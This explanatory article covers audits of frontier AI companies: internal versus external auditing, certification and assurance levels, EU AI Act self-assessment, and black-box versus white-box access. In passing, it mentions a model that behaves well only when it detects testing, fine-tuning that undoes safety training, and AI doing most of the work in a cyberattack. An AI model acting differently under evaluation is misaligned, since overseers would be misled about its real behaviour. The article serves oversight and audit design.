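# Internal and External AI Audits: Accuracy, Collusion and Incentives

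## What internal and external AI audits are

An AI audit is an examination of an AI company's systems, records or working practices to determine whether the company's claims are true or whether it meets a standard. Most of the debate concerns companies that make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Before releasing a model, these companies have their own staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and then publish an account of the results. Customers, insurers and governments have to decide how much to trust that account.

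In an internal audit, the auditors are employees of the company being audited, or contractors under its direction, and are organisationally separate from the people whose work they examine. In an external audit, an outside organisation examines the work and reaches its own conclusion.

### Audits, evaluations, red-teaming and certificates

An auditor compares evidence with a claim, a rule or a promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's claims, activities, records and technologies to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. In *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the International Organization for Standardization lists several things an auditor can hold an organisation to, including published standards,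 the law and the organisation's own policies.

A company that claims only to have thought about safety before launch will pass any check of that claim. Brundage and colleagues give roughly this example to explain why they want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to their own claims.

A model evaluation is a measurement. Someone puts a few hundred questions about viruses to a model and counts the right answers. The count becomes evidence in an audit once an auditor asks what it supports: whether the questions measure the ability that matters, whether the company tested the same version that it sells, and whether its conclusion follows from the score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the case of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may measure the ability to make a bioweapon or may only measure general microbiology. (Brundage and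 colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any analysis of a system or of the organisation behind it. They use "verification" for confirming a particular claim, and a frontier AI audit in their sense includes both.)

In red-teaming, testers attack a model by trying to get around its safeguards, using tricks a malicious user might try. If they fail, the company learns only that these testers failed with these methods in the time they had. That is useful evidence, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the company's public claims.

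Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product, system or organisation meets a stated standard. It comes after an audit, but many audits end with a list of problems and no certificate. Two certificates can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on what the auditors had access to. Brundage and colleagues propose grades for this, called assurance levels.

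By these definitions, most outside checking of frontier AI has so far been evaluation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes developers commissioning narrow technical tests from specialist organisations: METR on dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research on deception by models, and Irregular on hacking skills. Developers also obtain ordinary information-security certificates. The paper reports little evidence that anyone was giving assurance about how the companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

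### First, second and third parties

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party audits the organisation. For example, a hospital that wants to buy an AI system might send its own staff to examine the supplier. Third-party audits include certification audits and audits that a law or regulator requires.

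The hospital is an outsider, but it has its own interests. It has good reason to look closely for errors that could hurt its patients, but little reason to check whether the model helps strangers write computer viruses. So people who want audits to serve the public usually ask for third-party ones.

In AI, "third-party" has a looser meaning. The Frontier Model Forum applies it to outsiders who check a developer's tests or run their own, but also to specialists who design a test for the developer's internal use or help out when its staff are busy. Those specialists are helping the company assess itself. A company can also hand its whole internal audit function to an outside firm, as Gomez and colleagues point out. Whether an audit is internal or external therefore depends on who directs the work and who is responsible for the conclusion, rather than on who employs the auditors.

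### The three lines, and where an AI safety team sits

Companies in other industries commonly use the Three Lines Model to describe who checks whom. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional association, publishes the model. The current edition dates from 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*.

The first line is the managers and staff who make and run the product and are responsible for managing its risks. At an AI company, these are the researchers who train the model, the engineers who serve it to customers and the managers who set the launch date. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance and similar fields, who advise, monitor and challenge the operating teams. The third line is internal audit, whose staff tell the board whether the first two lines are controlling risk properly, but don't manage risk themselves.

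Several arrangements protect internal audit from management. In the edition of the Three Lines Model that the IIA replaced this year, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and its resources, and can meet that person without managers present. The auditors have unrestricted access to people and data, and they don't give assurance on any activity that they run now or ran recently. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new edition keeps the core structure, including the reporting line to the board. In *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), the IIA repeats that independence from management does not mean isolation from it.

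The IIA wrote its definitions for organisations of every kind, so we have to infer where a safety team belongs. A safety team that tests models for dangerous abilities and tells product managers when a risk looks too high is doing second-line work. Many such teams also train the model to refuse harmful requests or build the filters around it, which is first-line work because they are designing and running the controls themselves.

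In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks objects to this sort of overlap. He notes that information security staff both run controls and challenge other people's, and that the 2026 definition of the second line is so wide that half the company might fit it. He doubts that the model now helps a board decide anything. His criticism seems right about the boundary between operating teams and risk specialists, and AI safety teams are a good example. But it doesn't change the boundary around internal audit, which is the one that matters for this subject.

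A safety team that tests its own company's model is therefore not doing internal audit in the professional sense. Giving the head of safety a direct line to the board would not change this. The IIA allows risk officers to have one, but its earlier edition describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines", because their work is an integral part of management's decisions. The safety team's results inform the decision to launch. The team probably designed the test, and it may have built the safeguard under test. If the same people also assured the board that the test was sound, they would be assessing their own work.

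An internal auditor would examine the safety team's test, checking whether the team set the pass mark before it saw the results, whether anyone left results out, and whether a product manager pressed the team to finish early. The auditor can check all this without doubting the team's competence, and the team may well know more about the model than any auditor ever will.

Many companies have no internal auditors. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) says internal audit is not mandatory for all organisations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to assign responsibility for assurance over their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them decide who does the work, as Gomez and colleagues explain.

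### One claim, three examinations

Consider a hypothetical AI company that claims its model gives novices no meaningful help with a dangerous task. Its safety team recruited 80 volunteers with no relevant training. For one afternoon, 40 worked with the model and 40 with a search engine alone, and experts then marked their written plans out of 100. The model group averaged 31 and the search group 28. The team judged the 3-point gap too small to matter, and the company published the averages with the claim.

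| | Self-report | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the test? | The safety team | Internal auditors decide what to re-check, under a plan the board approves | The outside auditor, within a scope agreed with the company or set by law |
| Who sees the raw data? | The safety team, and any manager who asks | Internal auditors, if the company respects their right of access | The outside auditor, as far as the contract or the law provides |
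| Who writes the conclusion? | The safety team and its managers | The head of internal audit | The outside auditor, after the company has had a chance to correct errors of fact |
| Who can publish it? | The company | The company; the auditors report to the board and management | The outside auditor, if the contract or the law allows it |

The self-report may be honest, but a reader sees only two averages and a sentence, so they cannot tell what else the team could have reported.

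The internal auditors ask for the individual marks and find something the average had hidden: five volunteers in the model group scored above 70, and nobody in the search group did. They also find that the safety team chose its threshold for "meaningful" after the marks came in. For a danger of this kind, a few very successful novices might matter more than the average one. The auditors tell the board that the evidence does not support the claim as published, although neither finding proves it false. The company decides whether to tell the public.

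The external auditor can review the same records and also run a different test. In this example, the auditor asks for a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed, because refusals may hide what the model can do. (Brundage and colleagues list such versions among the things auditors may need.) The auditor also gives its volunteers two weeks instead of one afternoon. If the gap between the groups grows to 25 points, the claim has failed under conditions the company never tried, and the auditor can report this in its own name.

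The last column of the table describes an external audit that goes well. Brundage and colleagues write that, in practice, developers give outsiders access to private information under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. If the company picked the test, supplied only the averages and could veto the report, an "external audit" would differ little from the self-report. Some secrecy is justified, because the full findings might teach a reader how to do the dangerous task. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the complete report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted or summary version to everyone else.

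### Four ways an audit can fail

The auditor may not see the problem. An outside auditor who receives only the two averages won't learn about the five high scorers, and one who receives every transcript but knows no biology may not notice them. Even a careful auditor may examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole by a part, such as testing the public version of a model while the company's staff use a more capable one that nobody outside has examined.

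The auditor may see the problem and soften it in the report, for example by describing the five volunteers as "some variation between participants". Every word of the report is still true. The auditor may want money or hope for a job, or may simply be reluctant to make trouble for people they have come to like. If both the auditor and the company gain from the milder wording, the arrangement is collusion, even if they have never discussed it. An auditor can also soften the findings before the work begins, by accepting a scope that leaves out the individual marks. Softening is hard to count because a reader of the final report can seldom tell it from an honest failure to see the problem.

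Auditors may do their job and report a problem clearly, yet still be ignored. For example, they may tell the board that the evidence does not support a claim about a model, but management may reply that a competitor launches next week and release the model with the claim unchanged. Whether the company acts on an audit depends on powers outside the audit, such as a board willing to overrule its executives, a regulator who can block a release, or customers who will stop using the product.

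An audit can also fail because its report arrives too late, even if the finding is correct and the board takes it seriously. The model may, for example, have already been on sale for three months. This failure is likely at AI companies because they change their products so often. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts the model or the software around it. Gomez and colleagues, using figures from 2024, put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an audit that takes six months may describe a model that customers no longer use.

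Fixing one of these failures can leave the others in place or make them worse. Full access to the raw data doesn't help if the board ignores the report. An auditor the company cannot dismiss has less reason to soften its findings, but may need months to learn what the safety team already knows. Much of the disagreement about AI audits is over which failure is the most dangerous, and it has produced three main positions.

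Some people want certification to be based on independent outside audits, because they think nobody should have to take the word of a company or its employees that its product is safe. Others want auditors to work inside the company, arguing that only people with daily access to its staff and systems will find problems in time to act on them. A third group puts payment and licensing first. They believe any auditor, inside or outside, will eventually soften its findings if the company it audits can choose, pay and replace it.

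## The case for independent audits as the basis of certification

The argument for outside certification starts from the fact that the maker of an AI system knows far more about it than outsiders do. A hospital can try a system for a week before buying it, but it can't inspect the training data, read the results of tests that went badly or learn which safeguards the maker plans to relax. Insurers setting premiums and regulators deciding whether to allow a product have the same difficulty.

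A developer can assure buyers that its AI system is safe, but a developer whose system is dangerous has just as much reason to give that assurance and can use the same words. If every developer gives it, it doesn't help buyers tell safe systems from dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues describe the result as adverse selection, in which responsible developers pay for their precautions while careless ones make similar claims more cheaply.

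A certificate from someone else can separate the two groups only if the certifier would probably refuse a bad system. The certifier must therefore be able to recognise one, and must not lose by turning it away.

### What a certificate is worth

Suppose that 100 companies each sell an AI system, and that 80 of the systems are good and 20 are bad. A bad system does $1 million of damage on average, and a good one does none. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge $200,000 for each, leaving aside its own costs and profit. A certifier then examines all 100 systems and passes every good one, but also some of the bad ones.

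| Share of bad systems that pass | Certificates issued | Chance that a certified system is bad | Fair premium with a certificate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0% | $0 | $200,000 |
| 10% | 82 | 2.4% | $24,000 | $176,000 |
| 25% | 85 | 5.9% | $59,000 | $141,000 |
| 50% | 90 | 11.1% | $111,000 | $89,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 20% | $200,000 | $0 |

Before certification, the odds that a system is bad are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. When every good system passes, a certificate multiplies those odds by the share of bad systems that pass. If half of the bad systems pass, the odds fall to 1 to 8. If all of them pass, the odds don't change and the certificate is worthless. A maker's own assurance is just as worthless if every maker gives it.

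In practice, the insurer rarely knows what share of bad systems a certifier passes. Suppose it thinks the certifier is equally likely to be strict, passing 10% of bad systems, or to pass every system. A certified system then has about a 12% chance of being bad, and the certificate saves $79,000. That is less than half of what it would save if the insurer knew the certifier was strict. A strict certifier that can't prove it is strict therefore loses much of the value of its work, as do the careful companies that paid for it.

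The share depends on what the certifier can find and what it is willing to report. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues that outsiders are more willing to report problems than employees are. Even at a well-meaning company, internal auditors may anticipate what their managers want, or go easy on colleagues to avoid slowing them down. Apollo Research is itself an outside auditor, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and it concedes that outsiders have some perverse incentives too. Being outside the company is not enough if the certifier lives on fees from the companies it certifies, because it can then lose a great deal by refusing to certify one.

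### Standard, certifier and accreditation body

Other industries make a certifier's strictness more visible by having an accreditation body examine the certifier. A standards body writes the requirements, and the certifier examines companies against them. If the certifier is found to be incompetent or biased, the accreditation body can withdraw its recognition.

The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its work on AI. Among other things, the organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, consider the systems' effects on people and carry out internal audits. To be certified, a company hires a certification body, since ISO doesn't issue certificates. The body's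 auditors read the company's documents and interview its staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, oversee the certification bodies. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has covered those who audit AI management systems since 2025.

For the company mentioned earlier, which tested whether its model helped novices with a dangerous task, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be evidence that it has a procedure for assessing such risks and someone responsible for that procedure. The certifier doesn't repeat the experiment, so the certificate wouldn't be evidence that the model is harmless. Such certification may be good at screening out badly run companies but still let through a dangerous model from a well-run one.

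### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies much less on outsiders than this argument would suggest. Article 43 sets out how the maker of a high-risk AI system must show, before selling it, that it meets the Act's requirements. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. For nearly all of them, the 2024 text reproduced by Springlex (2024) has the maker follow a procedure called internal control, with no notified body involved. (A notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.)

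Under internal control, the maker confirms that its own quality management system meets the Act's rules and examines its own technical documentation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. It also checks its own design and development process. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception in Annex III. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* explains that their makers may choose between internal control and a notified body if they have applied the official European standards, and otherwise need a notified body. AI systems covered by certain older product laws, such as those on medical devices, follow the procedures in those laws.

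These are the 2024 rules. The European Commission's *Article 43* page notes that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has since changed the article. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the law also postpones the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Act's preamble explains why it gives outsiders such a small role. Professional certifiers had experience with the safety of physical products, but products such as hiring software pose different risks, so legislators limited outside assessment, at least initially. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it also argued that AI was changing quickly and that expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop. It expected strong enforcement after a product went on sale to make up for the lack of outside checks beforehand.

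Self-declaration has worked for many ordinary products. The CE mark on a kettle, for example, can rest on the manufacturer's own declaration. Brundage and colleagues explain that the manufacturer must base the declaration on tests against common standards, keep detailed records and accept legal responsibility if the product is unsafe. Authorities spot-check products and can order recalls or fines. A manufacturer that expects to be punished for a false declaration has a reason not to make one, so the declaration is some evidence that the product is safe.

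But the threat of punishment works only if somebody can discover the fault. An owner burned by a defective kettle knows it is faulty, but software that unfairly rejects older job applicants may go undetected for years because each applicant sees only their own rejection. Punishment also doesn't deter a maker who sincerely believes that a bad system is good. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about self-certification. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and two crashes then killed 346 people. The case shows that a regulator can delegate too much authority, even in an industry with long experience of certification. It doesn't show that all delegation is dangerous, since commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record overall.

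### What each kind of access lets an auditor rule out

An outside auditor achieves little if they can't see the problem. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access an auditor might have.

With black-box access, the auditor can put questions to the model and read its answers, but can't look inside. If the model explains how to carry out a dangerous task, the auditor has proved that a fault exists. But because nobody can try every possible question, the auditor can rule out misbehavior only on the questions tried and others much like them. The auditor also can't test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

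White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The auditor can also use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the result. With gradients, a program can search much more efficiently than by trial and error for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Some of these inputs look like gibberish that a human tester would probably never have typed.

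An auditor with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, which had hidden dangerous abilities without removing them. If a serious attempt at fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, the auditor has much better grounds for believing that the model lacks it.

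The paper's example of looking inside a model is a test for flattery, in which an auditor checks whether the model changes its answers to suit the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users and hope that the sample is representative. With white-box access, the auditor can test whether the model's activations differ between the two groups. If a classifier can't tell from the activations which group a user belongs to, the model is unlikely to be treating the two groups differently. Casper and colleagues caution that the methods for reading activations are imperfect, so this is stronger evidence but not proof. Grey-box access falls between the two and lets the auditor see some of the internal workings, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.

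Documentary access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, covers training data, code, internal test results and release plans. It lets an auditor check whether the company dropped unfavourable results, tested a different version from the one it sells or trained on illegal material. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse content that others had overlooked. In the experiment with novices, an auditor could have discovered the five high scorers only from such records, not from the model's weights.

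The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't specify how much of this access evaluators should get. Model makers can voluntarily sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, in addition to evaluating the models themselves. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early. In the latter case, they must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

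Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time without saying what these are in practice. Appropriate can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The paper proposes a level of access for each:

- Black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models.
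- Grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.
- White-box access with comprehensive information, for step changes in ability or when the decision to release depends on the result.

This is the paper's own reading, and it doesn't bind the companies. "Best practice" is a flawed measure because it depends on what companies already do. If they all allow only black-box access, then black-box access is best practice. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that such a habit could become a rule.

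### Auditing the whole company

The code calls for evaluations of models, but Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to examine the company as well. They propose "frontier AI auditing", in which a third party conducts the audit with deep but secure access to non-public information. The proposal covers companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best available, and mostly leaves aside open-weight models. Its many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which might carry out such audits, and of an AI insurance company, which might rely on them.

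The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each risk, auditors would examine the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

The scope is this wide to prevent abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about a model but wrong about the company. Two components may be harmless separately but dangerous together. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run it without the safeguards the auditor tested.

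The paper's independence rules are meant to reduce an auditor's reasons for going easy on a company. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose theirs. Audit firms should keep auditing apart from consulting, so that their staff don't judge work they helped design. People who move between an auditor and an AI company should observe a cooling-off period. Payment should not depend on the findings, and standard contract terms should make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them financially dependent on the companies they audit. They consider internal audit departments too close to the company to provide credible assurance on their own.

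An audit firm should also avoid relying on one client for much of its income. Other professions often limit each client to 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that this limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI, where there are few companies to audit, and that it may have to be higher. A higher limit would weaken the safeguard, because an auditor with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

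### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and want every audit report to state which one applies. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
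| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, extensive internal records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
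| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them and look for glaring faults in one system. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first examples.

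At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and confirm that the model they are examining is the one on sale. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

At AAL-3, auditors no longer make that assumption about most of the company's activities. One of their methods is compute accounting, which compares the computing power the company has with the uses it has declared. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so training one in secret should leave a gap in the accounts. Someone other than the audited company must pay for an audit at this level.

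AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a well-resourced company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and think the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. Both levels depend on tools for tracking computing power and detecting changes, and those tools didn't yet work at the necessary scale. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A certificate based on either of these levels would give buyers some protection against careless companies, but little against a company determined to lie. The levels are also defined by the kinds of problem an audit might miss, not by how often it would miss them, so an insurer still couldn't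 tell which row of the earlier table applies.

### Secrets and scarce experts

Critics object that deep outside audits are impractical because they would expose a company's most valuable secrets and because few people are qualified to do them.

AI developers have real secrets to protect. Anyone who stole the weights of a frontier model could run it without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that even with grey-box access, an evaluator could work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. An auditor with several clients might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

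However, Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which auditors can run white-box tests while the weights stay on the company's servers. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For fuller access, they could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors read confidential accounts while bound by contracts and legal penalties. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on its know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

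These answers are convincing for audits in which people read documents, interview staff and run tests on the company's premises, but less so for the permanent, automated access that the higher assurance levels need. Casper and colleagues call the design of a secure and flexible interface an open research problem. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried a system for running tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Confidentiality justifies controls on how auditors handle sensitive material, but it hardly justifies restricting them to asking the model questions.

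The shortage of experts is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for particular parts, such as biological weapons or computer security. Universities have many people with the right technical skills who could train as auditors. In other industries, demand for product testing eventually produced enough qualified laboratories, although often every company took part only once the law required it.

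Those laboratories had decades to develop. While AI evaluators are still scarce, a company that doesn't want outside evaluators could search half-heartedly for them and then use the exemption in the EU's code. The shortage also makes the independence rules harder to apply, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them and still own shares. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. This keeps some of their knowledge available but makes the audit somewhat less independent.

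There are only a handful of frontier companies, so a fairly small profession could start auditing them. But even a well-qualified outsider must first learn how the company works, and an AAL-1 audit may last only a few weeks. The company's own staff already know where it keeps its records, who argued against a launch and which test gave an odd result.

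## The case for auditing from inside the company

Supporters of internal audit think advocates of outside audits usually underestimate this head start. They argue that people already inside the company are the most likely to find a problem while someone can still fix it. Few supporters want a company's own employees to be its only auditors.

Some of what an auditor needs to know leaves no trace in the finished product. Suppose the filter blocking dangerous requests fails for an afternoon during internal testing, and an engineer happens to notice and restarts it. The filter is working when the model goes on sale, so an outsider who tests it finds nothing wrong, but an internal auditor who reads the incident log will ask why no alarm went off. Companies also use new models internally before selling them, and Gomez and colleagues report that outside checks still largely leave out the risks of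 this internal use. Brundage and colleagues, who want external audits, agree that even the best current outside assessments don't draw extensively on non-public information.

Internal auditors can also start earlier. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, observe that outsiders tend to audit AI systems after release, when the systems may already have harmed people. An internal auditor can object while the team is still choosing its training data, when changing or abandoning the product costs much less.

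A third advantage of internal audits is secrecy. Internal auditors work under the company's own security rules, so the company doesn't have to send another organisation a detailed description of its safeguards, which would be useful to an attacker. This advantage is limited, because employees can also leak or steal material.

Outside auditors also depend on records that the company's staff keep. If nobody wrote down which version of the model the volunteers used in the novice experiment, outside auditors can't recover that information, whatever access they have. Raji and colleagues expect internal audits to produce documents that third parties can later examine. On this view, a company that neglects internal audit will also be hard to audit from outside.

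### A method in five stages

The staged approach to internal AI audits goes back to Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They borrowed from industries with long experience of safety checks. Makers of medical devices, for example, must keep a history of each design, including the risks they considered and the tests they ran. Raji and colleagues called the resulting method SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

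The paper describes a fictional consultancy that has promised to respect principles such as privacy and non-discrimination. One of its clients wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, which principles apply and whom it could harm. They hardly touch the system itself. The booth seems fairly harmless, since the worst likely outcome is that some customers can't get their picture taken.
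2. **Mapping.** The auditors find out who built each part, interview them and begin a list of possible failures. The booth might ignore people with autism, or people whose culture doesn't expect them to smile for a photograph.
3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors check that the product team has written the necessary documents, such as a description of the training data, and can make it write any that are missing. Here they learn that about 78% of the faces in the data belong to people aged 45 or under.
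4. **Testing.** The auditors try to provoke the failures on their list and grade each risk by its likelihood and severity. They find that the booth works less well for some groups.
5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a final report. The company might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on.

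A second hypothetical client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. The same five audit stages could lead the company to cancel the project, because a false alarm might break up a family and a missed case might leave a child injured or dead.

Both cases are invented, so they illustrate the procedure but don't show how many faults it would catch. The auditors also judge the product against the company's own principles, and a vague principle is easy to satisfy. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how equally a system must perform across groups to count as fair. They call auditing "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which will make it unpopular with product managers who have launch dates to meet.

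Frontier models pose a further difficulty because they have many uses. A photo booth has one purpose, so its auditors can make a reasonably complete list of the ways it could fail. A general-purpose model may both write software and answer questions about viruses, and scoping it properly could take longer than the booth's entire audit.

### Schuett's argument for a direct line to the board

Under SMACTR, the auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for internal audit in the professional sense, meaning a permanent department that reports to the board and examines the company's risk management as a whole.

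He is mainly concerned that directors may not know what is happening in the company. Outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust that estimate.

Schuett gives OpenAI as a cautionary example. In 2023 its directors reportedly felt that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had withheld important information from them. The board fired him, but some of the directors had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. Schuett admits that we can't tell whether internal auditors would have changed anything, since many details remain private.

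He also expects internal auditors to catch weaknesses in a company's safety tests. The company may not have tested for a particular ability, so the auditors should ask how it chose its tests. Laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use, and the auditors could check this by trying to predict later results from earlier ones. Developers who evaluate their own model may play down a worrying score, which is a reason for an auditor to sit in when they discuss it. A model might behave well only because it detects that someone is testing it, and auditors with enough technical skill could look for that directly.

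Internal auditors could also check whether the company keeps its promises. When Schuett revised the paper in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed in their safety frameworks to pause if their safeguards proved inadequate. A pause would be expensive, so the people judging the safeguards had a strong reason to find them adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the safeguards were seriously assessed.

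Finally, an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous could take the concern to internal audit without breaking confidentiality. The auditors could then bring it to the board. Schuett concedes that this isn't a typical job for them.

OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he acknowledges that internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed it by weeks or months more. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak support for safety audits, because investors were reacting to mistakes everyone could see and may not react to a risk that nobody outside the company knows about.

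The evidence from other industries is more encouraging, though indirect. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. But companies that are already well run may be more likely to invest in internal audit, and auditors who can spot a false invoice may not recognize a bad test of a model's knowledge of biology. Schuett says that few people have expertise in both auditing and AI.

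### How such a department might work

Schuett does not specify what the auditors would do from day to day. Gomez and colleagues address this, starting with what the auditors should examine.

| Level of audit | What auditors examine | What they could miss | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are sound and filters withstand attack | Weak protection against theft of the model | Fast |
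| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use | How often attacks on the model succeed; whether its release was justified | Moderately fast |
| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and whether the company follows its safety policy | Controls that exist only on paper | Slowly |

Combining all three levels of audit costs the most, but makes a failing system harder to hide behind good paperwork. A company might be tempted to do only governance audits, because they are the cheapest and disrupt engineers the least. Gomez and colleagues give the credit agency Equifax as a warning. In 2017 it had written policies and lists of its risks, but it left known software flaws unrepaired and attackers exploited them.

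The next choice is who does the work. An in-house team gets to know the company well and keeps sensitive material inside it, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. A company can instead outsource the whole function to an audit firm. The firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, needs access to its secrets and may also want to sell it consulting. Under co-sourcing, the company keeps its own chief audit executive, who heads internal audit and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs.

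Gomez and colleagues prefer this hybrid because it is flexible. In the novice experiment, the chief audit executive could hire a biologist to check the marking but keep the most dangerous passages inside the company. The executive would still be there six months later to check whether the safety team had fixed the problem. The company would also not need a permanent expert on every risk.

They rate co-sourcing best for credibility and expertise, but these ratings are their own judgements and aren't based on comparing actual audits. The flexibility also has a drawback, because if only the chief audit executive sees the most sensitive evidence, the specialists have to trust that person's account of it.

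Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues think that's reasonable for governance but often too slow for models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan written that summer could have had the wrong priorities by then.

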